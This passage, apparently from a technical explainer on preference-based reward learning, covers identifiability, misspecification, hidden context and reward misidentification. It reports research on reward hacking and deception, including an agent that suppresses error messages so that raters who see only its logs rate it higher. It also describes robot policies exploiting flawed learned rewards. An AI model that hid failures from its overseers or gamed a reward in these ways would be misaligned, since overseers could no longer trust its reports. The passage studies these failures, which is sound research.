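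Some of the gaps have simpler explanations. UltraFeedback is the only training set drawn from the same source as the test. The safety datasets' raters may also have wanted different things from an answer, in which case a model could learn their preferences perfectly and still lose points on the test.

The connectivity figures are hard to interpret in absolute terms. By definition, connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's figure on its own test set is about 0.0009. Part of the gap may arise because the representations have thousands of dimensions, and estimating that many from 10,000 pairs lowers the smallest eigenvalue. Using the figures only to compare datasets is safer.

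### Learning an ordering without a formula for the scores

These results assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) study when an experimenter can recover a person's ordering of all the options without assuming that curve or any formula for the scores. Their results therefore rely more on assumptions about the options, the candidate orderings and the comparisons.

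The central condition is local strictness. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This rules out regions where raters are indifferent between all options. Suppose answers differ only in length and raters don't care about length between 100 and 300 words. Small changes to two answers of about 200 words never make one better than the other, so the preference is not locally strict. If answers also vary continuously in accuracy, and raters always prefer more of it, a tiny change in accuracy breaks any tie and the condition holds.

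The true preference and all the candidates must be locally strict, and the set of candidates must be closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of candidates is also a candidate.

The comparisons must also be exhaustive, meaning that the options the experimenter uses come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that the experimenter eventually compares every pair of these options. For example, a dataset with no answers that disclose private data fails this condition, however large it gets.

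Under these conditions, and a technical one on the set of options, Chambers and colleagues prove that the experimenter's estimates converge to the person's preference, provided the person always chooses according to a preference in the class. After each comparison, the estimate can be any candidate that agrees with all the choices so far. An algorithm's starting point, which in other cases can permanently determine an untested weight, therefore has no influence in the limit.

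Convergence here means that the fitted orderings get arbitrarily close to the person's true ordering. An ordering is the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y, and two orderings are close if every pair in either set has a nearby pair in the other. So if the person strictly prefers x to y, the fitted orderings eventually rank x above y, and do the same for options very close to them. Options that are nearly tied can stay in the wrong order for much longer.

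A second theorem by Chambers and colleagues allows for mistakes by the person choosing. The experimenter draws options at random from a distribution that gives every region some probability and almost never produces a tie. The person must choose the better option in each pair more than half the time, but the error rate can vary between pairs in any way. The estimator picks the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest choices, and it converges to the true preference in probability. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry raters and also a rater who errs exactly 10% of the time.

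Because the theorem is this general, it gives only an ordering. It also does not apply directly to language models. Texts are discrete, as are answers described by yes-or-no features, so no option has close neighbours and local strictness fails automatically. To apply the theorem, we would have to describe answers by continuous features and assume that raters' preferences vary smoothly with them.

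When the class of possible preferences is more restrictive, the comparisons can cover less of the space. Chambers and colleagues apply their result to expected utility, where a lottery's score is a weighted sum of its probabilities, much like a linear reward model. Comparisons within any small region then determine the preference over all lotteries, as long as the region extends in every direction. This is the same extrapolation that went wrong for answers longer than 300 words. It is valid if the class contains the true preference, as this application assumes, but comparisons from the small region can't confirm that it does.

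### Identified, but impossible to estimate

In the *Supplement to “Recovering Preferences from Finite Data”*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) show what happens when the class is not closed.

Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the candidates are all transitive, locally strict preferences. With exhaustive comparisons, only the true preference agrees with every choice, so it is identified. But after any finite number of comparisons, the experimenter can find a candidate that agrees with every choice so far and is almost useless for other comparisons.

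The construction is simple. Keep the correct order at the options already tested. Between each neighbouring two, make the score rise to 1, fall to −1 and then return. Suppose a person prefers larger numbers and has compared 0, 0.5 and 1 with one another. One score function that fits is:

| Option | Tested? | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | −0.5 |
| 0.17 | No | 1 |
| 0.33 | No | −1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0 |
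| 0.67 | No | 1 |
| 0.83 | No | −1 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 |

The function fits all three comparisons but ranks 0.17 above 1. Comparing those two would reveal the mistake, but the experimenter could then choose a new function with narrower spikes. Even after the experimenter tests 1,001 evenly spaced options against one another, which takes about half a million comparisons, the function still has a peak and a trough in every gap. If the scores at the tested options are also evenly spaced, the function orders a random untested pair correctly only about 56% of the time.

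As the gaps shrink, every option has both a peak and a trough right beside it, and the fitted preferences converge to complete indifference, whatever the person's true preference is. Complete indifference isn't locally strict, so this limit lies outside the class, and the class therefore isn't closed.

Identification concerns the one preference consistent with all the comparisons, whereas estimation produces a sequence of preferences, each of which has to fit only the comparisons made so far. In this example, later comparisons eventually rule out each spiky function, but there is always another one that fits the data so far.

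Restricting the class of functions removes the spikes. If everyone prefers more of something, such as money, the experimenter can exclude any function that falls as the amount rises. The experimenter can also limit how steep the score function can be, as Chambers and colleagues do in an application to consumption over time. Linear models with fixed features can't produce spikes.

A large neural network is flexible enough to represent many of them. Training may favour smoother functions, which would explain why reward models do much better than 56% on new pairs of a familiar kind. If so, this accuracy depends on the training method as well as the comparisons, and neither theorem about fitted preferences accounts for the training method.

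### From the right order to the right scores

Recovering the order of the options doesn't guarantee recovering their scores. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example where the fitted preference is exactly right at every step, but in the limit every option has the same score. The fitted scores at step k are the true scores divided by k, plus a constant. This preserves the order but shrinks the differences between scores towards zero, even if the constant is chosen to keep the overall size of the score function at 1.

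The example shows that when we estimate a utility function from finite data, it isn't enough for the function to be unique once we fix its scale and zero point. Economists often prove this kind of uniqueness and take it to mean that choices reveal the function. Chambers and colleagues avoid this problem by studying gambles over money, where everyone prefers more, and fixing the utility of the lowest payoff at 0 and the highest at 1. They prove that if the fitted preferences converge, so do the utilities, for expected utility and many related theories.

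In a Bradley–Terry model, shrinking the score differences would make the predicted probabilities wrong. This protects against shrinking only if the logistic curve is right, whereas fixing two scores protects against it without that assumption.

*Recovering utility* also has a theorem for raters who make mistakes. It requires the probability of choosing the better option to exceed one half by at least some fixed amount, however close the options are. Bradley–Terry raters don't meet this condition, since that probability approaches one half as the scores get closer. The 2021 theorem, which covers only the ordering, doesn't need this condition.

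Where the later theorem does apply, its error bound for score functions of limited steepness shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)), where d is the number of dimensions along which options vary. Halving the bound takes 4^d times as many comparisons, or 16 times as many for two dimensions and about a million times as many for ten. The usual bound for a linear model halves with four times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real preference may be much easier to learn, but they show how much faster ordinary reward modelling converges because it assumes a simple form for the scores.

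### One feature at a time or all at once

A fitted model can have untested features at every stage, even if the source of comparisons is rich enough that every feature is eventually tested.

Here is an invented illustration, which doesn't describe any real dataset. Suppose there is an endless list of features, and feature j differs in a share 0.1/j² of pairs, independently of the others. The first differs in 10% of pairs, the tenth in 0.1% and the thousandth in one pair in 10 million. The chance that feature j never differs in n comparisons is about e^(−0.1n/j²). Adding up the chances that each feature has differed at least once gives these expected numbers:

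| Comparisons | Features tested at least once | Features expected to differ in at least 126 comparisons | New pairs that differ in an untested feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 56 | 2 | 0.28% |
| 1 million | about 560 | 28 | 0.028% |

The third column uses the earlier figure of 126 informative comparisons to detect a weight of 0.5. A single comparison that tests a feature is far too little to measure its weight. Both feature counts grow with the square root of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many features require 100 times as many comparisons.

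With enough data, the estimated weight of any feature on the list approaches its true weight, so the model converges feature by feature. But a dataset of any finite size leaves infinitely many features untested, and the starting point or the prior still determines their weights. The largest error across all features may therefore not shrink as the dataset grows.

If the list of features is finite, a large enough dataset will probably test every feature, but that dataset may be too large to collect. With a list of 1,000 features, it would take about 1.26 billion comparisons for the last feature to differ in 126 comparisons.

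How much this matters depends on which pairs the model is used on. If they resemble the training pairs, only 0.28% of them differ in an untested feature after 10,000 comparisons, and that share keeps falling with more comparisons. The average error can then become small even though the largest error doesn't. But suppose rare features are somewhat more common in use, and feature j differs in a share 0.1/j^1.5 of those pairs. The ratio of training variation to variation in use is then 1/√j, which approaches zero as j grows. Connectivity is therefore zero, and Pukdee and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee at any sample size, even though every feature is eventually tested.

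Limiting the class would help here too. If we knew that the weight on feature j was between −1/j and 1/j, and kept our estimates in the same range, no weight after the 200th could be wrong by more than 0.01. We would need to test only the first 200 to reach that accuracy, and convergence for each feature would imply convergence for all features simultaneously. But this assumption implies that rare features are unimportant, and in the running example the rarest feature, disclosure of private data, has the largest weight.

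## What does it converge to when a feature is missing or the rater is misdescribed?

A fitted reward model converges as comparisons accumulate, even if no member of its class matches the raters. Pukdee and colleagues show that the limit is the member closest to the raters' preference probabilities, measured by KL divergence averaged over the comparison distribution. Training minimises the same loss as when a member does match, but the KL part can no longer reach zero.

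Because of that averaging, the limit depends on which pairs the raters see. Two developers who show the same raters different pairs, both with good coverage, will get the same model if the class contains the true scores. If it doesn't, they can get different models however much data they collect.

For a linear model, the limit satisfies one equation per feature:

average of (p − q) × (difference in the feature) = 0

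Here p is the raters' probability of preferring the first option, q is the model's prediction, and the average is over the comparison distribution. The model can be wrong about every pair, as long as its errors balance out for each feature it contains.

### A missing feature

Suppose raters give sources a weight of 1.5 and length a weight of 0.5, but the developer's model contains only length. The two answers in every pair differ by one unit in length and one unit in sources. Raters prefer the longer answer 88% of the time when it also has more sources, since σ(2) = 0.88, and 27% of the time when it has fewer, since σ(−1) = 0.27.

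The model can match only the overall rate at which raters prefer the longer answer. That rate depends on the mix of pairs:

| Pairs in which the longer answer has more sources | Longer answer preferred overall | Fitted weight on length (true weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 1.51 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 33% | −0.71 |

With the 90% mix, the weight on length is three times too large because it includes part of the effect of sources. The fitted model predicts that raters will prefer the longer answer 82% of the time in every pair, which is right on average for pairs like those in the data. If a language model trained on this score learns to pad its answers without adding sources, raters would prefer a padded answer to a shorter one with the same sources 62% of the time, and to a shorter one with more sources 27% of the time, but the fitted model would still predict 82% in both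 cases.

The weight is wrong even when length and sources are unrelated, as in the 50% row. Leaving out an unrelated feature doesn't bias the weight in ordinary linear regression, but in a logistic model it pulls the weight towards zero. This happens because the average of an 88% rate and a 27% rate is closer to 50% than the 62% that length alone would produce.

Pukdee and colleagues extend their error bound to the case where raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but the model class doesn't contain the raters' score function. The extended bound has two terms that don't shrink with more comparisons. The first is the closest model's error on the pairs in use. The second is that model's error on the comparisons, divided by connectivity, so a missing feature weakens the guarantee more when coverage is poor.

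### When the misfit shows

A developer who knows only the lengths of the answers would find nothing wrong in the 90% case, because the raters choose the longer answer 82% of the time, as the model predicts. The loss is 0.472 nats per comparison, while a model with both features would reach 0.387. Without that second model, the developer can't tell the extra 0.085 from ordinary disagreement among raters.

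Sorting the pairs by sources would reveal the problem, because the 82% splits into 88% and 27%. Collecting many judgements of each pair would also reveal it, even if nobody had thought of sources, because the rates for individual pairs would cluster around those two figures. Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so they don't allow the second check.

More varied lengths can also help. Suppose some pairs differ by two units of length, and the longer answer again has one more source in 90% of them and one fewer in the rest. Raters would prefer the longer answer 87% of the time, but a length weight of 1.51 predicts 95%. The developer would see that the model doesn't fit, but might well conclude that each extra unit of length matters less to raters than the one before.

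If the longer answer always has more sources, the model that includes sources as a feature and the one that omits them again fit equally well, so no check on these comparisons can reveal the missing feature.

### When no scores fit

In the sources example, the raters have a score function that the model class lacks. Sometimes no score function can represent the raters' preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Every option wins half its comparisons, so the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. It predicts 50% for each pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points at any sample size.

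Pukdee and colleagues built their synthetic test from cycles like this one. They started with preferences that followed known scores, then shifted some of the probabilities around cycles of three items. Each item gained against one neighbour exactly what it lost against another, so the closest Bradley–Terry scores stayed the same. They trained models on both versions and averaged the results over five runs:

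| Comparisons | Score error, without cycles | Score error, with cycles | Probability error, without cycles | Probability error, with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approach the same target in both versions, but the predicted probabilities stay much less accurate when there are cycles. The error was still falling at the largest sample size, so 0.066 is not the lowest it can go.

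The test confirms the theory in a fairly mild case. Its misfit leaves the target scores unchanged, whereas a missing feature changes the target itself. The table therefore doesn't show that misspecification distorts only the probabilities and leaves the ranking intact.

Pukdee and colleagues also advise suspicion of data that violates their independence condition for the Bradley–Terry model, as happens, for example, when someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one. I would treat such dependence only as a reason to look closer, because raters who follow the model perfectly will still produce dependent pairs if a developer shows them only similar answers. Pukdee and colleagues also acknowledge that dependence is difficult to test for in data as complicated as text.

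### Raters who want different things

Reward models usually receive the answers but no information about who compared them or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the judgements but isn't an input to the model. It can be the rater's identity, the rater's instructions, or a momentary lapse of judgement.

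Suppose 60% of raters value option A at 1 and option B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If every rater always picks the option they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and with a large sample the fitted model puts A ahead by about 0.41.

A better algorithm could not fix this using the same data. If the 60% valued A at 10 and the 40% valued B at 1, the comparisons would be the same, but average utility would favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that every deterministic method of learning from such comparisons gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population.

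Noise would help in this case. Bradley–Terry raters with these values would choose A only 44% of the time, because the 60% who prefer A do so weakly and often choose B by mistake. But noise does not help reliably. If the same 60% valued A at 3, A would win 57% of the time, although B's average of 4 would still be well above A's 1.8.

With more than two options, the fitted scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others. This is because, when every option has its own score, the balancing equation requires each option's predicted number of wins to equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the order of the scores matches the order of the wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for pairs drawn uniformly at random and scores that can take any value. If some pairs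 appear more often than others, or the scores have to come from a limited set of features, the order can differ from the Borda count.

The Borda count also explains why the fitted scores put B first in the earlier example of uneven attention. A beat each rival 60% of the time, but B's win rates against A and C averaged 64%.

The Borda count is equivalent to replacing each rater's value for an option with its percentile among all the options for that rater, then averaging these percentiles. Two raters who like the same option best therefore count the same, even if it is vital to one and the other only mildly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons would remove information that matters enormously to a minority.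 But they warn that giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Except for some unusual distributions, the scores rank the options in the same order as their average utilities if the deviations from each option's average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The example with A and B doesn't meet this condition because opinions of B vary far more than opinions of A.

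Another weakness of the Borda count, long known to voting theorists, is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater who wants A to finish ahead of B can claim that B is worse than a third option that has no chance of winning, which lowers B's average without changing A's.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores, then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. A low value suggests that hidden context matters. They tried this on HH-RLHF, where some raters compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. For the version that outputs a mean and a variance, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

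The method detected that the combined data mixed two goals, although nobody had labelled them. The r² measure is hard to interpret without a comparison like this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random mistakes as hidden context too. A low r² on a single dataset could come from careless raters as easily as from conflicting ones.

They also used the distributions to choose more cautiously, scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. With cautious scoring, the best distributional model did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32% of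 the time when it scored each answer by the average of its distribution.

Caution works here because few raters hate a refusal. It could be the wrong policy in the Pell Grant case, where the valuable answer is the one that divides people. The distributions also don't recover average utility. In the example with A and B, any mean-and-variance model that correctly predicts the 60% must give A the higher mean.

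### Preferences that go together

If some people like both of two options and others like neither, preferences for the two are correlated. A developer might want to know this to personalise answers or offer a varied selection. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations.

In the correlated probit model, the values that people place on n options follow a joint normal distribution. Comparisons of each pair reveal one percentage, the share of people who prefer one option to the other. Three options give three percentages, but the model has four unknowns, even after removing the scale and everything else that choices can never determine. With ten options, the model has 53 unknowns and the comparisons give 45 percentages.

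Pairwise win percentages don't determine how often people will choose each option when more than two are available. In an old example, a red bus from company X, a red bus from company Y and a blue bus each win half their comparisons against each of the others. If people who like one red bus nearly always like the other, half will choose the blue bus when all three are available, and a quarter will choose each red one. If tastes for the three buses are unrelated, a third will choose each.

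Asking people to choose the best of three would separate these cases, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices identify the whole model up to its normalisation. Their proof assumes that values follow a normal distribution. To estimate the model from limited data, they also require every ordering of every three options to have a probability of at least γ. Their bound on the number of observations grows as 1/γ²⁴, so halving γ multiplies it by about 17 million. Real data may require far fewer observations than the bound, but options that almost everyone ranks the same way will be a problem because they make γ small.

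Coverage also matters here, because every pair of options provably has to appear together in many of the three-way choices. This is feasible for a sushi menu but not for chatbot answers that each appear only once, so a reward model would have to describe the correlations through shared features instead.

In simulations, the researchers gave each model a person's ranking of four options and asked it to predict the person's choice between two others. When average values were equal and the correlations were random, the model trained on pairs was right 51% of the time, and the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 67%. The advantage was smaller on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. For the most frequently rated Netflix films, best-of-three training raised accuracy from 56% to 61%, but an ordinary model with no correlations also reached 61%.

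The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The ordinary model's best two kinds of sushi to offer were fatty tuna and regular tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The best-of-three model paired tuna with sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike.

Some developers already have suitable data. For example, each ranking by the InstructGPT contractors contains several best-of-three choices. Splitting a ranking into separate pairs discards this information unless the developer records which pairs came from the same person.

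### Raters who see only part of what happened

The rater can also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a rater who judges an AI agent from a partial record, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the record with the higher expected return under that belief.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. With invented returns, skipping the installation gets 0, a failure with a visible error gets −4, and a failure with a hidden error gets −5 because hiding the error makes the fault harder to repair. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation. The expected return of a clean log is then −0.5, so the rater prefers it to a visible error 97% of the time. A rater who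 saw everything would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one only 27% of the time.

With more comparisons, the fitted model's estimates become more precise but stay wrong. If a given course of events always produces the same record, the fitted return converges, up to a constant, to the return the rater would expect after seeing that record, and hidden failures get a return of −0.5. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever looks best to the rater.

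Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to them, the first policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes raters overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that raters underestimate its results less, for instance by printing long logs that raters would rather not read.

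Building the rater's beliefs into the model may not fix the problem, because even when those beliefs are known exactly, unlimited comparisons can leave some returns undetermined. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. The rater's comparisons then depend only on the average of the two returns, so returns of 6 and 6 fit as well as 0 and 12. If the 12 is the return for suppressing errors, the second pair rewards the agent for doing so every time.

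In other tasks the comparisons determine everything important, and Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the returns. They tested the remedy on four versions of two toy tasks, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training with the correct beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined the returns there either.

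With real raters, someone would have to find out what each person believes after seeing each record. Learning those beliefs from the same comparisons is risky. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses this problem for rewards inferred from behaviour. It describes Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an algorithm that learns a person's goals and decision process together, and favours the simplest combination, always admits degenerate solutions. Separate evidence about beliefs would avoid that difficulty, as would paying for raters to see the full record in some comparisons, one of the alternatives that Lang and colleagues mention.

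### Priorities that span many decisions

Some preferences concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a program sends each food delivery to one of two neighbourhoods, and a person wants each neighbourhood to get half. We ask this person where one delivery should go, with the neighbourhoods otherwise equal. The right answer depends on where the other deliveries went, which the question doesn't mention. If the person picks at random, their comparisons look the same as those of someone who doesn't care, and a rule that sends every delivery to the same neighbourhood fits them perfectly.

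In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call such priorities inseparable. Their examples include proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment. They prove that comparisons about single cases can't identify the most strongly inseparable priorities, even if the learner knows in advance that such priorities may exist. Weaker kinds affect the comparisons, but a learner that treats each case separately can misinterpret the effect and choose a poor rule.

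They also consider people whose priorities conflict in a single case, such as saving a thousand strangers or their own mother. Forcing a choice may produce an arbitrary answer, which the learner then treats as evidence. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. Those simulations assumed that the learner already knew the relevant features and that each priority concerned one feature, so they covered conflicting priorities but not inseparability. In the delivery example, the person who wants equal shares and the person who doesn't care could both say they were undecided.

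Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state the priorities that single cases can't express, either in text or through structured questions, and interpreting their comparisons in that light. Someone could say, for example, that each neighbourhood should get half. The method works only if people can put their priorities into words, and the developer would still have to learn how much inefficiency those people would accept to keep the shares equal.

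## Can a reward model pass its tests and still have the wrong features?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they don't test any feature that the training pairs didn't test.

In the running example, models that weight disclosure at −3, 0 and +3 therefore get exactly the same accuracy, no matter how many pairs the developer holds out.

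Rare features barely affect accuracy, just as they barely affect the training loss. If disclosure differed in 0.1% of pairs, getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 2,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point.

### How optimisation finds the feature

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing answers. When a developer uses the model's scores to choose or train behaviour, the answers being scored change.

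Suppose a developer uses the reward model whose disclosure weight stayed at its random starting value of 0.4 to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers a language model writes to a prompt. Suppose also that 1% of the language model's answers disclose private data and, independently of that, a quarter are both correct and brief. The top possible score is 2.9, for a correct and brief answer that also discloses private data. At least one of the 64 answers gets that score about 15% of the time, so the chosen answer is 15 times as likely to disclose private data as a typical one. With a weight of +3, every disclosing answer outscores every other answer, and the chosen answer discloses private data 47% of the time.

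If the starting value had been negative, the same procedure would have filtered disclosures out. Selection therefore favours the features that a reward model overvalues. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a paper on interpreting how training changes language models, describes the general risk that, when a reward is underspecified, a model can pick up any feature correlated with the behaviour its developers want and optimise that instead.

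### Three robots with good test scores

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of this failure. It used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert policy. They then made the expert act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced 324 trajectories of varying quality. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes.

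Tien and colleagues trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward function. They tested it on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other trajectories, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
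|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The learned reward function was wrong, because it scored failing policies above successful ones. In the reaching task, it gave the failing policy an average return of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The figures were 277 and 124 in feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in itch scratching. The low success rates alone don't show that the reward was wrong, because reinforcement learning can fail even with a good reward function.

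More comparisons helped unevenly across tasks. Going from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603 in feeding, but only from 0 to 0.013 in itch scratching. In reaching, success rose from 0.040 to 0.100 while the average true return fell from −13 to −43. The underlying data also grew less than the number of comparisons did, because the 780 comparisons came from 40 trajectories and the 52,326 from 324. All the trajectories came from the same noisy expert, so the larger dataset contained more of the same kinds of behaviour.

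### The spoon behind the head

The feeding robot shows how a reward function can be right on nearly all its data and badly wrong elsewhere. In one dimension, let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. The true reward penalises the absolute distance |d|, but the learned reward penalises d.

| Position of spoon | d | Penalty on absolute distance | Penalty on signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
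| 20 cm in front | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | 20 | −20 |

Few if any of the recorded trajectories took the spoon behind the person's head, so the comparisons barely distinguished the two penalties. A penalty of −20 is a bonus, and the policy learned to move the spoon towards the head and even past it. As in the earlier example of answers longer than 300 words, raters saw a feature over only part of its range.

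The reaching robot failed in a different way. Its training data contained a slight correlation between joint speed and reward, and the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recorded trajectories. But the trained policy folded its arm and spun it much faster than anything in the data, and the small weight multiplied by a very large speed outweighed the penalty for missing the target. The same reward model correctly scored an arm that reached the target above a folded arm that wasn't spinning.

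### Which changes helped the robots

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the network's input also included joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features, the policy improved drastically. Its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors they left in. Test accuracy was also slightly higher without the distractors, so the comparisons contained some evidence that these features were irrelevant.

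Removing distractor features didn't help the feeding robot, because its reward model had learned the wrong relationship between reward and a feature that is part of the true reward, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Deleting irrelevant features can't correct that kind of error, and in most applications a developer wouldn't know which features to delete.

Leaving out relevant features did more damage. When the reward model couldn't observe what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the contents, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy that also couldn't observe the food but was trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time. When the reward model could observe every relevant feature, success was 97% here but 60% in the main experiment, so results on a single task can vary a lot with the set-up.

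In the itch-scratching task, the network had all the measurements it needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the right spot, but it failed to learn this until the researchers added a feature that indicated it directly. Performance then rose sharply.

Using a larger network did not solve the problem. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping and scale. The larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training trajectories (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the trajectories that reinforcement learning produced (0.71 against 0.60). Noisy labels had a similar effect, and some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

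HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is a partial exception in the study. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it above the good one. With 52,326, it scored the good policy far higher, and Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining poor performance to reinforcement learning. So high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't always come with a wrong reward, and the risk seems lower when a single input feature explains nearly all of the true reward.

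These are small networks in simulated tasks, with computer-generated labels. Later work has mostly extended the finding to language models, but some of it addresses the practical problem seen in the robot tasks. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) notes that a developer with an opaque reward function has to run reinforcement learning in full to find out whether the reward matches what people want. It proposes learning the reward as a decision tree that people can read.

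### Low error and high regret

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that low average error doesn't rule out such failures. They define a reward model's error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards over the data, divided by the true reward's range. They define a policy's regret as how far its true return falls below the best possible return, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

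The theorem assumes that some policy has a regret of at least L and that the state-action pairs it visits together make up less than a fraction ε of the data. There is then a reward function with an error below ε for which this bad policy is optimal.

The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except where the bad policy goes, and there it assigns the highest reward that occurs anywhere. This model is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, and never by more than the full range of the true reward, so its average error relative to that range is below ε. The bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step under this model, so no other policy can beat it.

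The construction also works for comparisons. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently from the data, changing the scores of a share ε of answers affects at most a share 2ε of pairs, so held-out accuracy falls by at most 2ε. Language easily meets the theorem's condition because there are far more ways to write a bad answer than any dataset can contain.

The theorem proves only that such a reward function exists. Whether training produces it depends on the starting point and the algorithm, as with any weight that the comparisons do not determine.

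Low error guarantees low regret when the data cover every option and the error is small enough. For a single choice among options, the regret is at most the average error divided by the rarest option's share of the data. If that share is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below one in ten million, which is far lower than reward models for language achieve.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

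Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide evidence from language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and which sample of text each version saw. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 reward models per size.

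The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 69.2% for chatbot answers and 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different candidates as the best of 16 more than half the time.

Some of those disagreements could be between near-ties, and models with about 70% accuracy can also disagree on familiar pairs. The scores are stronger evidence. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the answers a model chose significantly lower than that model did. Models from the same pretraining run gave scores in between, so they shared some of that model's mistakes. Larger models didn't close the gap. As reinforcement learning progressed, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the language model's answers, particularly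 when training did little to keep the language model near its starting point.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a related result for ten reward models trained from the same base model, Gemma-2B-IT, on the same preference data. Their scores for the same answers varied substantially. Constant offsets could not explain the variation, but differences in scale might explain part of it, and those alone would not change which answers the models choose.

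Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how ten leading reward models ranked individual tokens. They relate this to "model multiplicity", where models perform equally well on a test but differ in their internal representations or individual predictions. The differences between base models are systematic and appear across model sizes, unlike the haphazard differences produced by a random seed.

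### When all the models are wrong together

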